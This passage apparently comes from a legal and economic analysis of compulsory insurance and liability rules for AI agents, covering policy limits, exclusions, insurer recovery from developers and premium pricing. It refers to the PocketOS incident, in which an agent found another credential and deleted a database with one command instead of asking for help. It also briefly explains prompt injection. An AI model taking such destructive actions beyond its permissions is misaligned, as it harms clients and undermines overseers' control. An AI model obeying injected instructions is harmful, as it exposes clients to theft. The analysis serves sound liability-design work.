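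Goudkamp also doubts that manufacturers will often pay. He notes that product liability claims in Britain are expensive and rarely succeed, and suspects that insurers will mostly sue the drivers of other vehicles, whose own insurers can pay a judgment. If he is right, these suits will move money between motor insurers and do little to make the software safer. A similar rule for AI agents would have the same weakness unless the legislature also gave insurers a claim they could realistically win against developers.

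## Writing an insurer-pays-first rule for AI agents

The British Act built on motor insurance law, under which it is usually clear what counts as a car or a crash. A legislature writing a similar rule for AI agents would have to define much more for itself, including which agents need cover, what qualifies as an accident and which losses the insurer pays for.

A legislature writing an insurer-pays-first rule for AI agents would have one detailed model. In October 2020 the European Parliament (2020) asked the European Commission for a law that would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and require them to insure, and it attached a full draft. The vote was 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions (European Parliament, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, 2020). The Commission left the insurance duty out of its 2022 proposal, which it has since withdrawn. The draft predates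 today's agents, but it proposes an answer to most of the questions a legislature would face.

### Which agents need cover

The Parliament's draft would list every high-risk system and critical sector in an annex, so a deployer could look up whether it had to insure. But a new kind of dangerous agent could run for about a year without compulsory cover, because the Commission would review the list at least every six months and an addition would take effect six months after adoption. The Parliament wanted strict liability to apply anyway if an unlisted system caused repeated serious harm. It also wanted a later listing to apply retroactively from the first incident, but insurers don't normally sell cover for a loss that has already happened.

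A law could instead require insurance by sector. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes compulsory membership of shared insurance funds in finance, healthcare and human resources. An employer would have to join if its AI made more than, say, 10,000 employment decisions a year. A regulator can count decisions, but a threshold like this suits harms that build up over many decisions, such as biased hiring, better than it suits a single large loss. PocketOS worked in none of the three sectors, and its agent deleted the database with one command.

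Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a think-tank brief that draws on the British car rules, sorts agents into five levels by how much control the user keeps. Interface thinks strict liability might suit the fifth level and perhaps some agents at the fourth, but it concedes that measuring autonomy is an open research problem. Autonomy is also a poor guide to danger, since an agent that follows a fixed script could empty a client's account, while one that sorts holiday photographs unsupervised can do little harm to strangers.

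An agent's permissions are a better guide to whether it needs cover. The law could require cover for any agent that can move other people's money, change or delete data held for others, sign contracts, or publish statements about people. This is close to Faure and Li's preferred test of whether a loss could bankrupt the operator. They point out that the proposed AI Act classed recruitment software as high-risk because it affects human dignity, although it is unlikely to bankrupt anyone. A permissions test would have to depend on what an agent can access, whatever its owner intended, since PocketOS had created its token only to manage web domains.

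The legislature would also have to decide whether to exempt firms that use the approval control. If a person must approve every payment, the agent arguably can't move money by itself. In the invented example, an exempt firm would pay $8,000 for the control and expect to lose $800 of its own assets a year. A firm that insured without the control would pay $20,000, so nearly every firm would adopt the control. But the four remaining losses a year would leave clients about $7.2 million short, and some firms would approve every request without reading it. Requiring firms that use the control to insure as well would cost them more but protect their clients.

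### What counts as an accident

Under the Parliament's draft, an operator would be liable for harm caused by any "physical or virtual activity, device or process" that its AI system drove. This rule works for injuries but is too broad for financial losses. An agent that wins a contract for its owner causes a loss to the rival bidder, and an insurer should not have to pay for that.

The law could require payment whenever the deployer would be liable for the same act by an employee. Employers are already liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if they chose and supervised them well. This test would be easier to apply than one that limits payment to malfunctions or to actions outside the agent's instructions. Under those limits, the client would have to prove what the instructions were and how the system should have behaved, without access to either.

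Without a statute, courts would struggle to apply that doctrine to agents. As Weil and colleagues explain, an employer is liable only if the employee is, and no court has held software liable. A statute could tell courts to judge the agent's act as if a person had done it. Victims of software would then have much the same claim as victims of people, which answers part of the fairness objection to the British rule. This would cause some delay, because the insurer could dispute whether a competent employee might have made the same mistake, but that dispute should be short in cases like a deleted database or a payment to the wrong account.

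Any test that depends on fault gives insurers a reason to make fault harder to prove. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* warns that a liability insurer can reduce its payments through legal manoeuvres, such as having policyholders destroy records of their carelessness, instead of preventing harm. Interface recommends compulsory logging of agents' decisions. The law could also presume that the agent was at fault if the deployer can't produce the log.

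Which insurer pays also depends on whether the policy is tied to the date of the event or the date of the claim. Suppose an agent enters a wrong figure in March, the deployer closes down in December, and the client discovers the loss in January. Under an occurrence policy, the insurer that covered the deployer in March pays, but under a claims-made policy, the insurer at the time of the claim pays, and the deployer may no longer have one. Occurrence cover protects victims better, but Trout notes that insurers struggle to price or prevent losses that emerge years later. The Parliament would have allowed claims for property and financial loss for up to ten years after the damage, and claims for injury for up to 30. A shorter period for financial claims would make occurrence cover easier to sell.

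### Which losses the insurer pays for

The British car rule covers the harms that cars cause, and agents mostly cause others.

| Harm | British car rule | European Parliament draft | Option for AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | Covered without a cap | Covered up to €2 million | Cover it |
| Damage to physical property | Covered up to £1.2 million | Covered up to €1 million | Cover it |
| Payment to the wrong account | Not covered | Unclear | Cover the missing sum |
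| Deleted client data | Not covered as a purely financial loss | Unclear | Cover restoration and some lost income |
| Defamation | Not covered | Covered if it causes a verifiable economic loss | Cover it under a separate, lower limit |

The entries for payments and data are unclear because the draft doesn't specify whether deleted records count as property or whether a missing payment counts as immaterial harm. It covers damage to property and "significant immaterial harm" that leads to a verifiable economic loss. Unlike the EU's product liability rules, it lets companies claim.

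Legislatures hesitate to cover purely financial losses because they can spread from one business to many others. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, hotels on the drivers' routes might have lost business too. One workable limit would be to pay only those whose money, records or reputation the agent acted on directly. That would include the rental firms and the drivers whose bookings disappeared, but not the hotels.

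Defamation fits the scheme least well, because an insurer can't sensibly pay until someone has decided whether the statement was false. Afroze proposes standard amounts for harms that are hard to value. A victim of discriminatory hiring software, for example, might receive a fixed sum based on the seniority of the job, and more if they could prove special losses. Fixed sums would speed up payment, but legislators would have to guess what a damaged reputation is worth.

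### Attacks by outsiders and deliberate misuse

An attacker may be able to steal from a deployer's clients through the deployer's agent. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and the agent follows them when it reads the text. A rule that covers only the agent's own mistakes would leave these victims unpaid.

The Parliament's draft offers a compromise for systems that are not on its high-risk list. The operator must compensate the victim if an outsider who interfered with the system is untraceable or has no money, which will be true of most hackers. This is sensible for agents because the deployer chooses what the agent can read and what it can do afterwards. The approval control could also stop a payment that an attacker had requested.

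Covering attacks could encourage more of them. Trout describes how insurance can lead third parties to commit crimes, as when kidnappers expect a larger ransom from an insured victim. An insurer-pays-first rule could attract people who trick an agent into sending money to an accomplice and then claim as the victim. Insurers would need time to investigate suspicious claims, so the law should set a deadline for ordinary payments and allow an extension when there is evidence of fraud.

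Insurers normally refuse to cover harm that a deployer deliberately causes with its agent, but the law could make them pay innocent victims and then seek repayment from the deployer. Determined criminals would not buy a policy, and Weil and colleagues doubt that governments could make them, especially if the criminals use models whose weights anyone can download.

### Who has to hold the policy

The Parliament would have required two kinds of operator to insure. The "frontend operator" has some control over the risk and benefits from the system, which describes a deployer. The "backend operator" continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support, which describes many developers. Each would be liable to the victim for the whole loss. They would divide that loss according to their degree of control, but only after the victim had been paid in full.

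Faure and Li object that requiring several parties to insure against the same loss adds unnecessary costs. In the PocketOS case, three companies might have needed policies. Faure and Li would place the duty to insure on the one party that controls the activity, as motor law attaches it to the vehicle. For most agents, that party is the deployer, because it decides what the agent may do.

The Parliament also suggested linking insurance to the product. A developer could buy one policy for all its customers and include the cost in the subscription. Every deployer would be insured, and the insurer would deal with a single, well-informed buyer. But the premium would be flat, so it would give no firm a reason to adopt the control. The law could fix this by requiring the developer to pass on a discount to customers who switch the control on. The developer can often see that setting more easily than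 an outside insurer can.

Faure and Li would let whoever holds the duty prove ability to pay in other ways, such as through bank guarantees, bonds or a company's own reserves. They warn that if only insurance counted, insurers would in effect license AI, because a firm that couldn't find cover would have to stop using the technology. BP had no insurance for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill but was still able to pay enormous sums. Similarly, a bank could prove that it can cover a $2 million claim, while a firm with $200,000 would in practice need a policy.

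### Which exclusions the law should allow

A law that required only "liability insurance" might achieve nothing, because a deployer could comply by buying a policy that does not cover its agent's mistakes. Afroze reports that the insurer W.R. Berkley has introduced an exclusion for claims involving any actual or alleged use of AI in several types of liability policy. The statute therefore has to specify the risks that a qualifying policy must cover.

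Deployers could also defeat the mandate through their own contracts. A deployer that capped its liability to clients at $100 would need hardly any insurance. The Parliament's draft voids any agreement that limits the victim's rights under it. *S. 2937* (2025), U.S. Senator Dick Durbin's bill on the liability of developers and deployers, addresses unconscionable limits on liability. A legislature might let large companies negotiate caps with each other, but outsiders and small clients need protection from them.

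Insurers will still want to set conditions, such as keeping the approval control on. Faure and Li recommend European motor law's approach, under which the victim can claim directly from the insurer, and the insurer can't refuse the claim because the policyholder breached the policy. After paying, the insurer can try to recover the money from the policyholder.

That protects the client but weakens the condition. Suppose a firm in the example tells its insurer that it uses the control, pays the lower premium of $8,000 and leaves the control off. If its agent causes a loss, the insurer pays the client $2 million and can recover at most the firm's $200,000. The firm's expected penalty is 1% of $200,000, or $2,000 a year, so cheating costs it $10,000 a year, while an honest firm pays $16,000 for the premium and the control. The threat of recovery is too small to keep these firms honest, so an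 insurer would have to check during the policy that the control is on.

### How high the limit has to be

With a $1 million limit, the control cuts the annual premium by $6,000 (0.6% of the limit) and the firm's own expected losses by $1,200. The combined saving of $7,200 is less than the control's $8,000 cost, but a higher limit can make the saving exceed the cost.

| Policy limit | Saving on the premium | Saving on the firm's own assets | Is the $8,000 control worth buying? | Unpaid part of a $2 million loss |
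|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $3,000 | $1,200 | No | $1.3 million |
| $1 million | $6,000 | $1,200 | No | $800,000 |
| $1.5 million | $9,000 | $1,200 | Yes | $300,000 |
| $2 million | $12,000 | $0 | Yes | $0 |

The control becomes worth buying at a coverage limit of about $1.13 million, provided the insurer can see the control and prices it accurately. Real losses vary in size, which raises this minimum. Suppose half the losses were $500,000 and half were $3.5 million, so the average was still $2 million. The insurer would never pay the part of the larger losses above the limit, so it would have less reason to lower the premium for using the control. The lowest limit that makes the control worth buying would rise to about $1.97 million.

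The Parliament's draft sets a low cap of €1 million on liability for property and financial harm, and requires insurance only up to that amount. If the same figures applied in euros, the firm's liability under the draft would not exceed its insurance cover, so its own assets would not be at risk and the control would save it only €6,000. The draft does allow a client to claim more under its contract. Everyone harmed by the same operation of the system shares one cap, so if a single faulty operation cost 40 clients €100,000 each, each would receive €25,000.

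Faure and Li suggest capping compulsory insurance but not liability. This makes little difference to a firm with $200,000 in assets, but a firm with $1 million in assets and a $1 million policy would have $2 million at stake and would buy the control.

High limits also raise premiums. Without the control, a $1 million policy would cost about $10,000 and a $2 million policy about $20,000, and some harmless businesses would give up their agents. The law could reduce this problem by tying the limit to the damage an agent can do. A firm that blocked payments above $50,000 a day would then need a smaller policy, which would give it another reason to restrict its agent.

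### Proposals for insuring agents

Interface recommends insurance for agents on the model of the British car rule, but cautions that users of highly autonomous agents might deploy them carelessly if they had the same protection from liability as the person inside a self-driving car. The law protects that person because they have little control. Britain will also require official authorisation before a car may drive itself, whereas a deployer usually has to judge for itself whether an agent is safe. Both points favour keeping the deployer liable and making its premium depend on its precautions.

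Anat Lior, a legal scholar quoted by Weil and colleagues, sees insurance as a way to have strict liability without stifling innovation. She expects strict liability alone to drive companies with few resources out of the market because they would fear bankruptcy. But a firm with only $200,000 has less to fear than she suggests, since its expected loss without insurance is just $2,000 a year. Her argument better fits a company with a few million dollars, because it could pay most of a claim, and doing so could ruin it.

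Weil and colleagues make a broader case for requiring AI agents to be insured. They argue that the risks vary widely between products, may grow as AI improves, and often come from start-ups that couldn't pay large damages. They also argue that a compulsory premium would make managers notice risks they might otherwise dismiss. The research company Aioi R&D Lab funded their report, and one co-author works for the insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa, which already sells a policy for AI risks.

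They also suggest making developers pay for disasters that nearly happened. If an agent caused $50,000 of damage but also created a 0.001% chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe, a court could add $50 million in punitive damages. That is 25 times the largest policy in the example, so an ordinary deployer's insurance could not cover it.

As Weil and colleagues note, courts could extend strict liability themselves, but only a legislature can require insurance. Recent American bills have focused on liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would treat a deployer as a developer if the deployer substantially changed the product or deliberately misused it contrary to the warranty. A firm that ran an unmodified agent as intended would take on no new liability under that provision, so it would have nothing new to insure.

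### A broad mandate or a deep one

Trout mainly objects that compulsory insurance for everyone would prevent little harm. He imagines a mandate that covers many developers and deployers, includes small and frequent losses, sets limits of around $100 million and allows many exclusions. He expects several large insurers to compete for this business, make only a modest effort to estimate the risk in advance, and mostly wait to set prices based on claims. With so many different policyholders, checking each one would cost too much. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give a disproportionate share of their attention to policies above about $100 million, and the invented firms need policies a fiftieth of that size.

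Trout prefers a mandate for the few developers of the most advanced models. It would cover only named catastrophic risks, such as critical infrastructure failure, with a limit of $2 billion or more. Developers could not use a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent company, because it would share the parent's overconfidence. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse limits much above $500 million, so the developers would have to form a mutual insurer or the government would have to make insurers pool the risk. Either way, one specialised insurer would have billions of dollars at stake on a handful of clients, and would study the danger before anything went wrong.

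Trout's point about small policies is serious for the thousand firms. Persuading one firm to adopt the control saves an insurer $12,000 a year in expected claims, which would not pay for much of an expert's time. Across all thousand firms, however, the saving is $12 million a year. Since the firms run the same kind of agent, the insurer could build one automatic check of the approval setting and use it for all of them. Car insurers did something similar with monitoring devices, although car policies are small. A broad mandate can improve safety if such checks are cheap and reliable. Without them, Trout is probably right that a mandate would do little to prevent harm. It would still compensate victims, a benefit his comparison mostly leaves aside.

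The two mandates also cover different harms, so a legislature could adopt both. A developer's policy against named catastrophes would pay nothing to a client whose records a supplier's agent had deleted, and would not encourage the supplier to buy an approval control. The thousand firms' $2 million policies add up to $2 billion, the same as Trout's suggested minimum for one developer, but each covers only its holder's liability and they could not be combined to pay for one disaster.

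A deep mandate would also work only if developers were liable for catastrophes. The Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026) would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for critical harms, provided they did not cause the harms intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The bill went back to the state Senate's Assignments Committee in May 2026. If a law like it passed, a $2 billion liability policy would have very little to cover.

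## Recovering the payment from the developer

Once an insurer has paid a client's $2 million loss, it can bear the cost or try to recover some of it from the developer. If it bears the cost, it will charge deployers more, which gives them a reason to be careful. Higher premiums will barely affect the developer unless its agent becomes so expensive to insure that customers leave. The insurer's claim against the developer is therefore the scheme's main way of giving the developer a direct financial reason to fix its product.

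### Finding out why the agent failed

The insurer first needs records of what the agent read, which commands it sent, what permissions it had, which version of the model it used and whether anyone approved its actions. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose assessing losses from such records. They expect claims over database commands to be easier to verify than claims over what a model wrote, and they think insurers may need lower coverage limits for claims over what a model wrote.

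These records can disappear quickly. Under the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI deletes a customer's content within 30 days of the contract ending, unless the law requires it to keep the content or the customer has agreed otherwise. A deployer that cancels its subscription could therefore lose evidence that its insurer needs. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers choose technical specialists in advance and encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. Under an insurer-pays-first rule, the client should not have to wait for that report, so the insurer would have to investigate after paying.

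The next step is to repeat the task many times in a test copy of the deployer's system, because a language model can behave differently on each attempt. If the agent deletes the database in, say, 12 of 200 attempts, investigators can then change one thing at a time and see whether the deletions stop.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | At PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Deletions nearly stop with a different model | The agent searched for another credential instead of asking for help |
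| Application | Deletions stop when the product requires a person's approval | The agent could send the order without anyone approving it |
| Deployer's settings | Deletions stop when the agent has fewer permissions | A token that could delete data was in a file the agent could read |
| Another supplier | The same order does less damage at a different supplier | Railway carried out the deletion immediately |

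Rare failures are harder to reproduce. If an agent makes a mistake once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who runs it 200 times has about a 2% chance of seeing the mistake. The model may also have changed since the loss. OpenAI's agreement allows the company to update its services periodically, and a developer may withdraw a model before a case reaches court. Tests on the replacement are weak evidence about the model that caused the loss.

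Even a good investigation may find that several changes would each have prevented the loss. At PocketOS, either a token with narrower permissions or a confirmation step would probably have prevented it. Someone must still judge what each company should have done.

### Taking over the deployer's claim or the victim's

An insurer's chance of recovering its payment from the developer depends on whose claim it takes over. In ordinary subrogation, it takes over the deployer's claim, subject to any liability cap in the deployer's contract. Under a rule like section 5 of Britain's 2018 Act, it takes over the victim's claim instead.

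The deployer's claim is usually worth little. The standard terms of two large model developers are similar.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Most that the developer will pay | Fees for the previous 12 months | Payments in the previous 12 months |
| Main exceptions to that cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct |
| Outsiders' claims the developer will cover | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only |
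| Outsiders' claims the customer must cover | Those about the customer's inputs or prohibited uses | Those about the customer's applications, content or breaches of the agreement |
| Disputes | Arbitration, with no class actions | Arbitration |

OpenAI has revised its agreement since May 2025, but ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, found the same exceptions to the liability cap in a version dated January 2026. The exception for gross negligence lets an insurer seek more than the cap, but only if it can prove extreme carelessness. Anthropic's terms have no such exception and also cap strict product liability claims, though they apply only as far as the law allows.

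OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also include terms specifically for agents. Customers decide what access an agent has and are "responsible for actions" it takes. They must also provide suitable oversight and monitor their accounts for mistaken payments. An insurer that takes over a deployer's claim can therefore expect OpenAI to argue that the deployer failed to supervise its agent.

Google's terms may give it another defence. According to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*, Google changed them in October 2026 to bar customers from using AI agents for high-risk activities. A deployer that ignored the ban would have broken its contract with Google, which would make it harder for its insurer to blame Google.

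Developers already accept some liability for what customers do with their models, through their promises on intellectual property. Google Cloud offers additional indemnities for listed services, including generally available versions of Gemini. OpenAI withdraws its protection for outputs if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features. A developer could similarly promise to cover certain losses caused by agents for customers that kept the approval control on. That would give deployers a reason to use the control and the developer a reason to make it work.

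A contract claim is also difficult because the insurer has to show that the developer broke a promise. OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. That helps the insurer if a safeguard described in the documentation didn't work, but the documentation is unlikely to include a promise that an agent will never make a bad decision. Anthropic disclaims any promise that its services or outputs will be accurate or free of errors.

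Taking over the victim's claim avoids the caps, but the victim may not have a claim against the developer. To win in negligence, the insurer would have to show that the developer owed the victim a duty of care and was careless, for example in its testing. Product liability doesn't require carelessness, but it often excludes business losses, as the European directive does. An insurer could therefore recover nothing for a client's deleted records, even though no cap applies.

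Even if the insurer's claim succeeds, it could have to pay back some of the money. Suppose it recovers $1 million from OpenAI over an application that the deployer built. Under the agreement, OpenAI could ask the deployer to reimburse it for an outsider's claim about that application. If the deployer has only $200,000, the same insurer might have to cover the other $800,000. Goudkamp notes a similar problem with the British rule, where an insurer that sues the person in charge of a car may itself have to cover that person's liability.

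### What recovery is worth to the developer

Suppose all thousand hypothetical firms use the approval control. They have four losses a year, totaling $8 million. If the developer is at fault in 30% of the losses, its faults cause $2.4 million of harm. If insurers recover half of that from the developer, it pays $1.2 million a year.

The developer could halve these faults with a fix that costs $500,000 a year. The fix would prevent $1.2 million of harm and save the developer $600,000 in payments, so the developer would buy it. But the developer's net gain would be only $100,000, so a fairly small obstacle to recovery could change its decision.

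| What insurers recover when the developer is at fault | Developer pays without the fix | Developer pays with the fix | Yearly saving | Is the $500,000 fix worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole loss | $2.4 million | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | Yes |
| Half the loss | $1.2 million | $600,000 | $600,000 | Yes |
| Half the loss, but insurers drop a quarter of claims | $900,000 | $450,000 | $450,000 | No |
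| A capped sum of $6,000 | $7,200 | $3,600 | $3,600 | No |

The last row assumes that each firm pays the developer $500 a month and that the contract caps liability at twelve months' fees.

Legal costs can have the same effect even without a cap. The insurer doesn't know at first which losses were the developer's fault, so it may have to investigate all of them. Its average recovery is 30% of $1 million, or $300,000 per loss. If investigating and suing costs more than that on average, the insurer will not try. For a $50,000 loss, the average recovery would be only $7,500, which would pay for very little expert work. The developer would stop buying the fix if insurers gave up on more than one in six of their good claims.

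Developers also pay their own lawyers. If defending a claim cost $200,000, the fix would save the developer another $120,000 a year by preventing 0.6 claims a year. That would give the developer more reason to buy the fix, but only if insurers brought the claims.

Recovery also lowers the premium the insurer needs to charge deployers. If the developer is at fault equally often with and without the control, the insurer recovers 15% of all its payments. The premium then falls from $20,000 to $17,000 for a firm without the control, and from $8,000 to $6,800 for a firm with it. The control still saves the firm $10,200 in premium, so it is still worth buying for $8,000.

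### The case against Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how long it can take to make the manufacturer of an automated system pay. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) describes the accident. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. With Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system on, the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, both of whom were standing beside the SUV.

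The lawsuit began in 2021, and in August 2025 jurors found Tesla 33% responsible, even though the driver had been looking for his phone. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

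An insurer that had paid the victims would normally recover only compensation from the developer, because punitive damages don't reimburse a loss. A developer facing only that claim has less reason to settle. Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Without the punitive damages, it would have owed less than that.

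Delay can also weaken a developer's incentive to buy a fix. More than seven years after the crash, the appeal was still undecided. Suppose the developer in the example also expected to pay seven years after each loss, without interest. Even at a 3% interest rate, the $600,000 it would save by buying the fix would be worth only about $488,000 today, less than the fix costs. Courts can correct this by adding interest from the date of the loss.

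The appeal could also affect what insurers can demand of developers. In July 2026, business groups asked the court to reject what they see as a new legal duty to adopt non-standard safety features in cars. If the court agrees, AI developers might make a similar argument. An insurer that blamed a developer for omitting a confirmation step would have a harder case if few competing products had one.

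Insurers have interests on both sides of such disputes. They may benefit when they can recover from a manufacturer, but they also sell liability cover to manufacturers and have to pay when verdicts grow. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* lists the American Property Casualty Insurance Association on its cover page among the groups supporting Tesla.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also supported Tesla. As Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports, they want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce Tesla's bill from about $243 million to about $170 million.

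Tesla has settled other cases since the verdict. One concerned a fatal 2023 crash that had led to a federal defect investigation, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026). Another arose when a Tesla using Autopilot hit a fire engine in California, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reports in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) that that settlement was confidential. The judge had earlier found the name "Autopilot" misleading and let the family pursue claims of fraudulent misrepresentation. An insurer might bring a similar claim against a developer that exaggerated how safely its agent could work alone.

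Settlements cost the manufacturer money, so they can still encourage safer design. But when the terms are secret, other insurers don't learn what similar claims are worth or what evidence persuaded the manufacturer to pay.

### How often insurers recover from manufacturers

There appear to be no public figures on how often motor or property insurers recover from manufacturers. Goudkamp's view that British insurers will mostly pursue other drivers is a prediction, though a plausible one. He points out that a claimant may struggle to work out which company in a corporate group was responsible, and then to enforce a judgment against it if it is based abroad. An insurer can handle these problems better than an injured pedestrian can, but it still has to pay to solve them.

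Motor insurers sometimes agree not to pursue each other, under what Morgan calls a "knock for knock" agreement. Each insurer pays for its own policyholder's losses, whoever caused the accident. This saves legal costs, and two insurers with similar customers lose little by it, because the claims they give up roughly cancel out. The drawback is that the insurer of the more careless drivers no longer pays for the damage they do to others.

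Such an agreement would make less sense between a deployer's insurer and a developer's insurer. In the example, all the recoveries go from the developer's insurer to the deployers' insurers, so the deployers' insurers would give up $1.2 million a year and get nothing in return. But if one company insured both the deployer and the developer, it would gain little by claiming from itself. The losses would then be missing from the developer's record, and the developer might never pay a higher premium for its faults.

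Insurers may also depend on developers for information. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers work with model developers to track how policyholders use AI and whether their controls are on. An insurer that relies on a developer for this may hesitate to sue it. Morgan expects the threat to refuse cover to work against carmakers, but it is weaker against AI developers, because an insurer that refused to cover one of the three main suppliers would lose many customers.

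### Making recovery easier

A legislature could give insurers a right, which no contract could limit, to recover from developers. That right would also have to cover financial losses and override any promise by the deployer to reimburse the developer.

Developers would probably raise their prices. In the example, the developer would need another $1,200 a year from each firm to cover its payments, but the insurer could lower its premiums by the same amount. The firms would be worse off only by the legal costs, and they would benefit if the developer bought the fix. A legislature could meet the objection that developers can't foresee every use by setting a higher cap instead of abolishing caps. A cap of $1 million per loss would leave the example unchanged, because insurers recover no more than that. The right to recover would still be worth little against an application developer with hardly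 any money, unless that developer was insured too.

A duty to share logs would make any of these claims cheaper. The duty should also require developers to keep a copy of the model version involved, so that investigators can test it. Morgan suggests that motor insurers could require their own recording devices if carmakers don't cooperate. An insurer of agents could require the deployer to keep its own log of commands and permissions, but that log wouldn't include the developer's test results or earlier reports of the same fault.

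Courts can order companies to hand over such evidence, but usually only after a lawsuit has begun. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports on a family who accused Tesla of repeatedly withholding records of impact tests. That case wasn't about automated driving, but it shows how a dispute over records can become a major part of a lawsuit. A duty to hand over evidence as soon as an insurer reported a loss would help the insurer decide whether to sue.

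Fixed shares would avoid most investigations, but they could leave the developer with too little reason to prevent harm. Suppose the developer had to reimburse 30% of every loss, whatever the cause. It would pay $2.4 million a year, twice as much as when insurers recovered half of each loss it caused. But buying the $500,000 fix would save it only $360,000, which is 30% of the $1.2 million of harm the fix prevents.

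The developer's share would have to be about 42% to make the fix worthwhile. At that share, the approval control would cut a deployer's premium by only about $7,000, so the deployer would not spend $8,000 on it. No single share in this example would lead both the developer to buy the fix and the deployers to use the control. Recovery based on fault can do both, because the developer pays a large part of the losses it causes and nothing for the rest.

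As a compromise, the developer's share could vary according to facts that are easy to check. The developer might pay nothing if the deployer had switched off the control, and most of the loss if the agent had got around a working permission limit. Morgan says motor insurers use "rough and ready rules" to settle fault in ordinary crashes without experts. Similar rules would suit small losses caused by agents, for which a full investigation would cost more than the insurer could recover.

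Arbitration could make larger claims cheaper and quicker to resolve, since the parties can choose arbitrators who understand the technology. Developers' contracts already require it, but in a form that doesn't help insurers much. Anthropic's customers outside Europe must arbitrate in San Francisco and give up the right to join a class action. An insurer with fifty similar claims from fifty deployers might have to argue each one separately and lose one of its main advantages over an individual victim. Anthropic's terms also bar customers from transferring their rights without its consent. Subrogation usually arises by law rather than by transfer, so this may not stop an insurer, but it gives Anthropic another point to contest.

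A statutory arbitration panel could hear similar claims together and publish its decisions with clients' private data removed. Insurers could then better judge which claims were worth bringing, and developers would know which faults they were likely to pay for.

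## Pricing cover for an AI agent

An insurer that recovers little from developers has to pay claims out of deployers' premiums, and it has to set those premiums before it knows which agents will cause losses. The example so far assumes that the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out and knows what the approval control is worth. Real insurers also have expenses, and they have very few past claims from which to estimate what agents' mistakes cost.

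### From expected loss to premium

The calculation starts with expected claims, which in the example are $20,000 a year for a firm without the control and $8,000 for a firm with it.

The policy's terms determine how much of each loss the insurer pays. The example uses a $2 million limit and no deductible. With a $50,000 deductible, the insurer would pay $1.95 million per loss, so expected claims would fall to $19,500 and $7,800. With a $1 million limit and no deductible, they would fall to $10,000 and $4,000.

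The insurer also has to pay brokers, investigators and claims staff. If it adds 25% for these expenses, the premiums become $25,000 and $10,000. The control then saves a firm $15,000 in premium, although it prevents only $12,000 of expected harm, because the charge for expenses falls along with the claims. That discount may be too large, since checking the control also costs money. If expenses were a fixed $4,000 per policy, the premiums would be $24,000 and $12,000, and the $12,000 saving would still exceed the control's $8,000 cost.

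Finally, the insurer needs money for bad years. If all thousand firms use the control, they pay $10 million in premiums, which leaves $8 million after expenses, enough for four losses. Even if the firms' losses are unrelated, five or more will occur in over a third of years. To pay every claim in about 97 years out of 100, the insurer needs enough for eight losses, so it must hold another $8 million in reserve. Investors who supply that money will want a return on it.

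| Per firm, per year | Without the control | With the control |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $20,000 | $8,000 |
| Expenses at 25% | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Premium | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| Extra for bad years, if investors want a 10% return | $1,200 | $800 |

The figure in the last row is small enough to leave out of the rest of the example, but it would be much larger if one fault could affect many of the firms at once.

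### Measuring how much risk a firm brings

The invented firms are identical apart from their precautions, so those that take the same precautions can pay the same premium. Real deployers differ in other ways, so an insurer also needs a measure of exposure, meaning a quantity that rises with the risk. In car insurance, miles driven is one such measure.

Most insurers price AI cover with measures they already use. *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, by the consultant Joerg Proeve in Insurance Thought Leadership, reports that technology companies can usually buy a standard liability policy with an AI clause added. The insurer sets the premium from revenue, headcount, line of business and past claims, as it would for payroll software. Vouch, which insures start-ups, also counts the capital a company has raised, because a richer company has more to lose in a lawsuit. If insurance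 were compulsory, capital would be a poorer guide to the size of claims, since victims could collect from the policy even if the deployer had no money.

| Measure of exposure | How the insurer gets it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | From the firm's accounts | Ignores how much the firm uses agents |
| Number of agents | From the firm's own count | One busy agent can do the work of fifty idle ones |
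| Tool calls (commands the agent sends to other software) | From the developer's or the firm's logs | Counts reading a file the same as deleting a database |
| Value of assets within reach | From an inspection of the agent's permissions | Ignores how often the agent acts |

Trout and colleagues call revenue and company size crude measures, and would prefer insurers to measure AI use directly, for example by counting the requests a firm sends to a model. They expect this to make cover affordable for light users, who now subsidise heavy ones. But the number of requests, like the number of tool calls, is a poor measure of risk.

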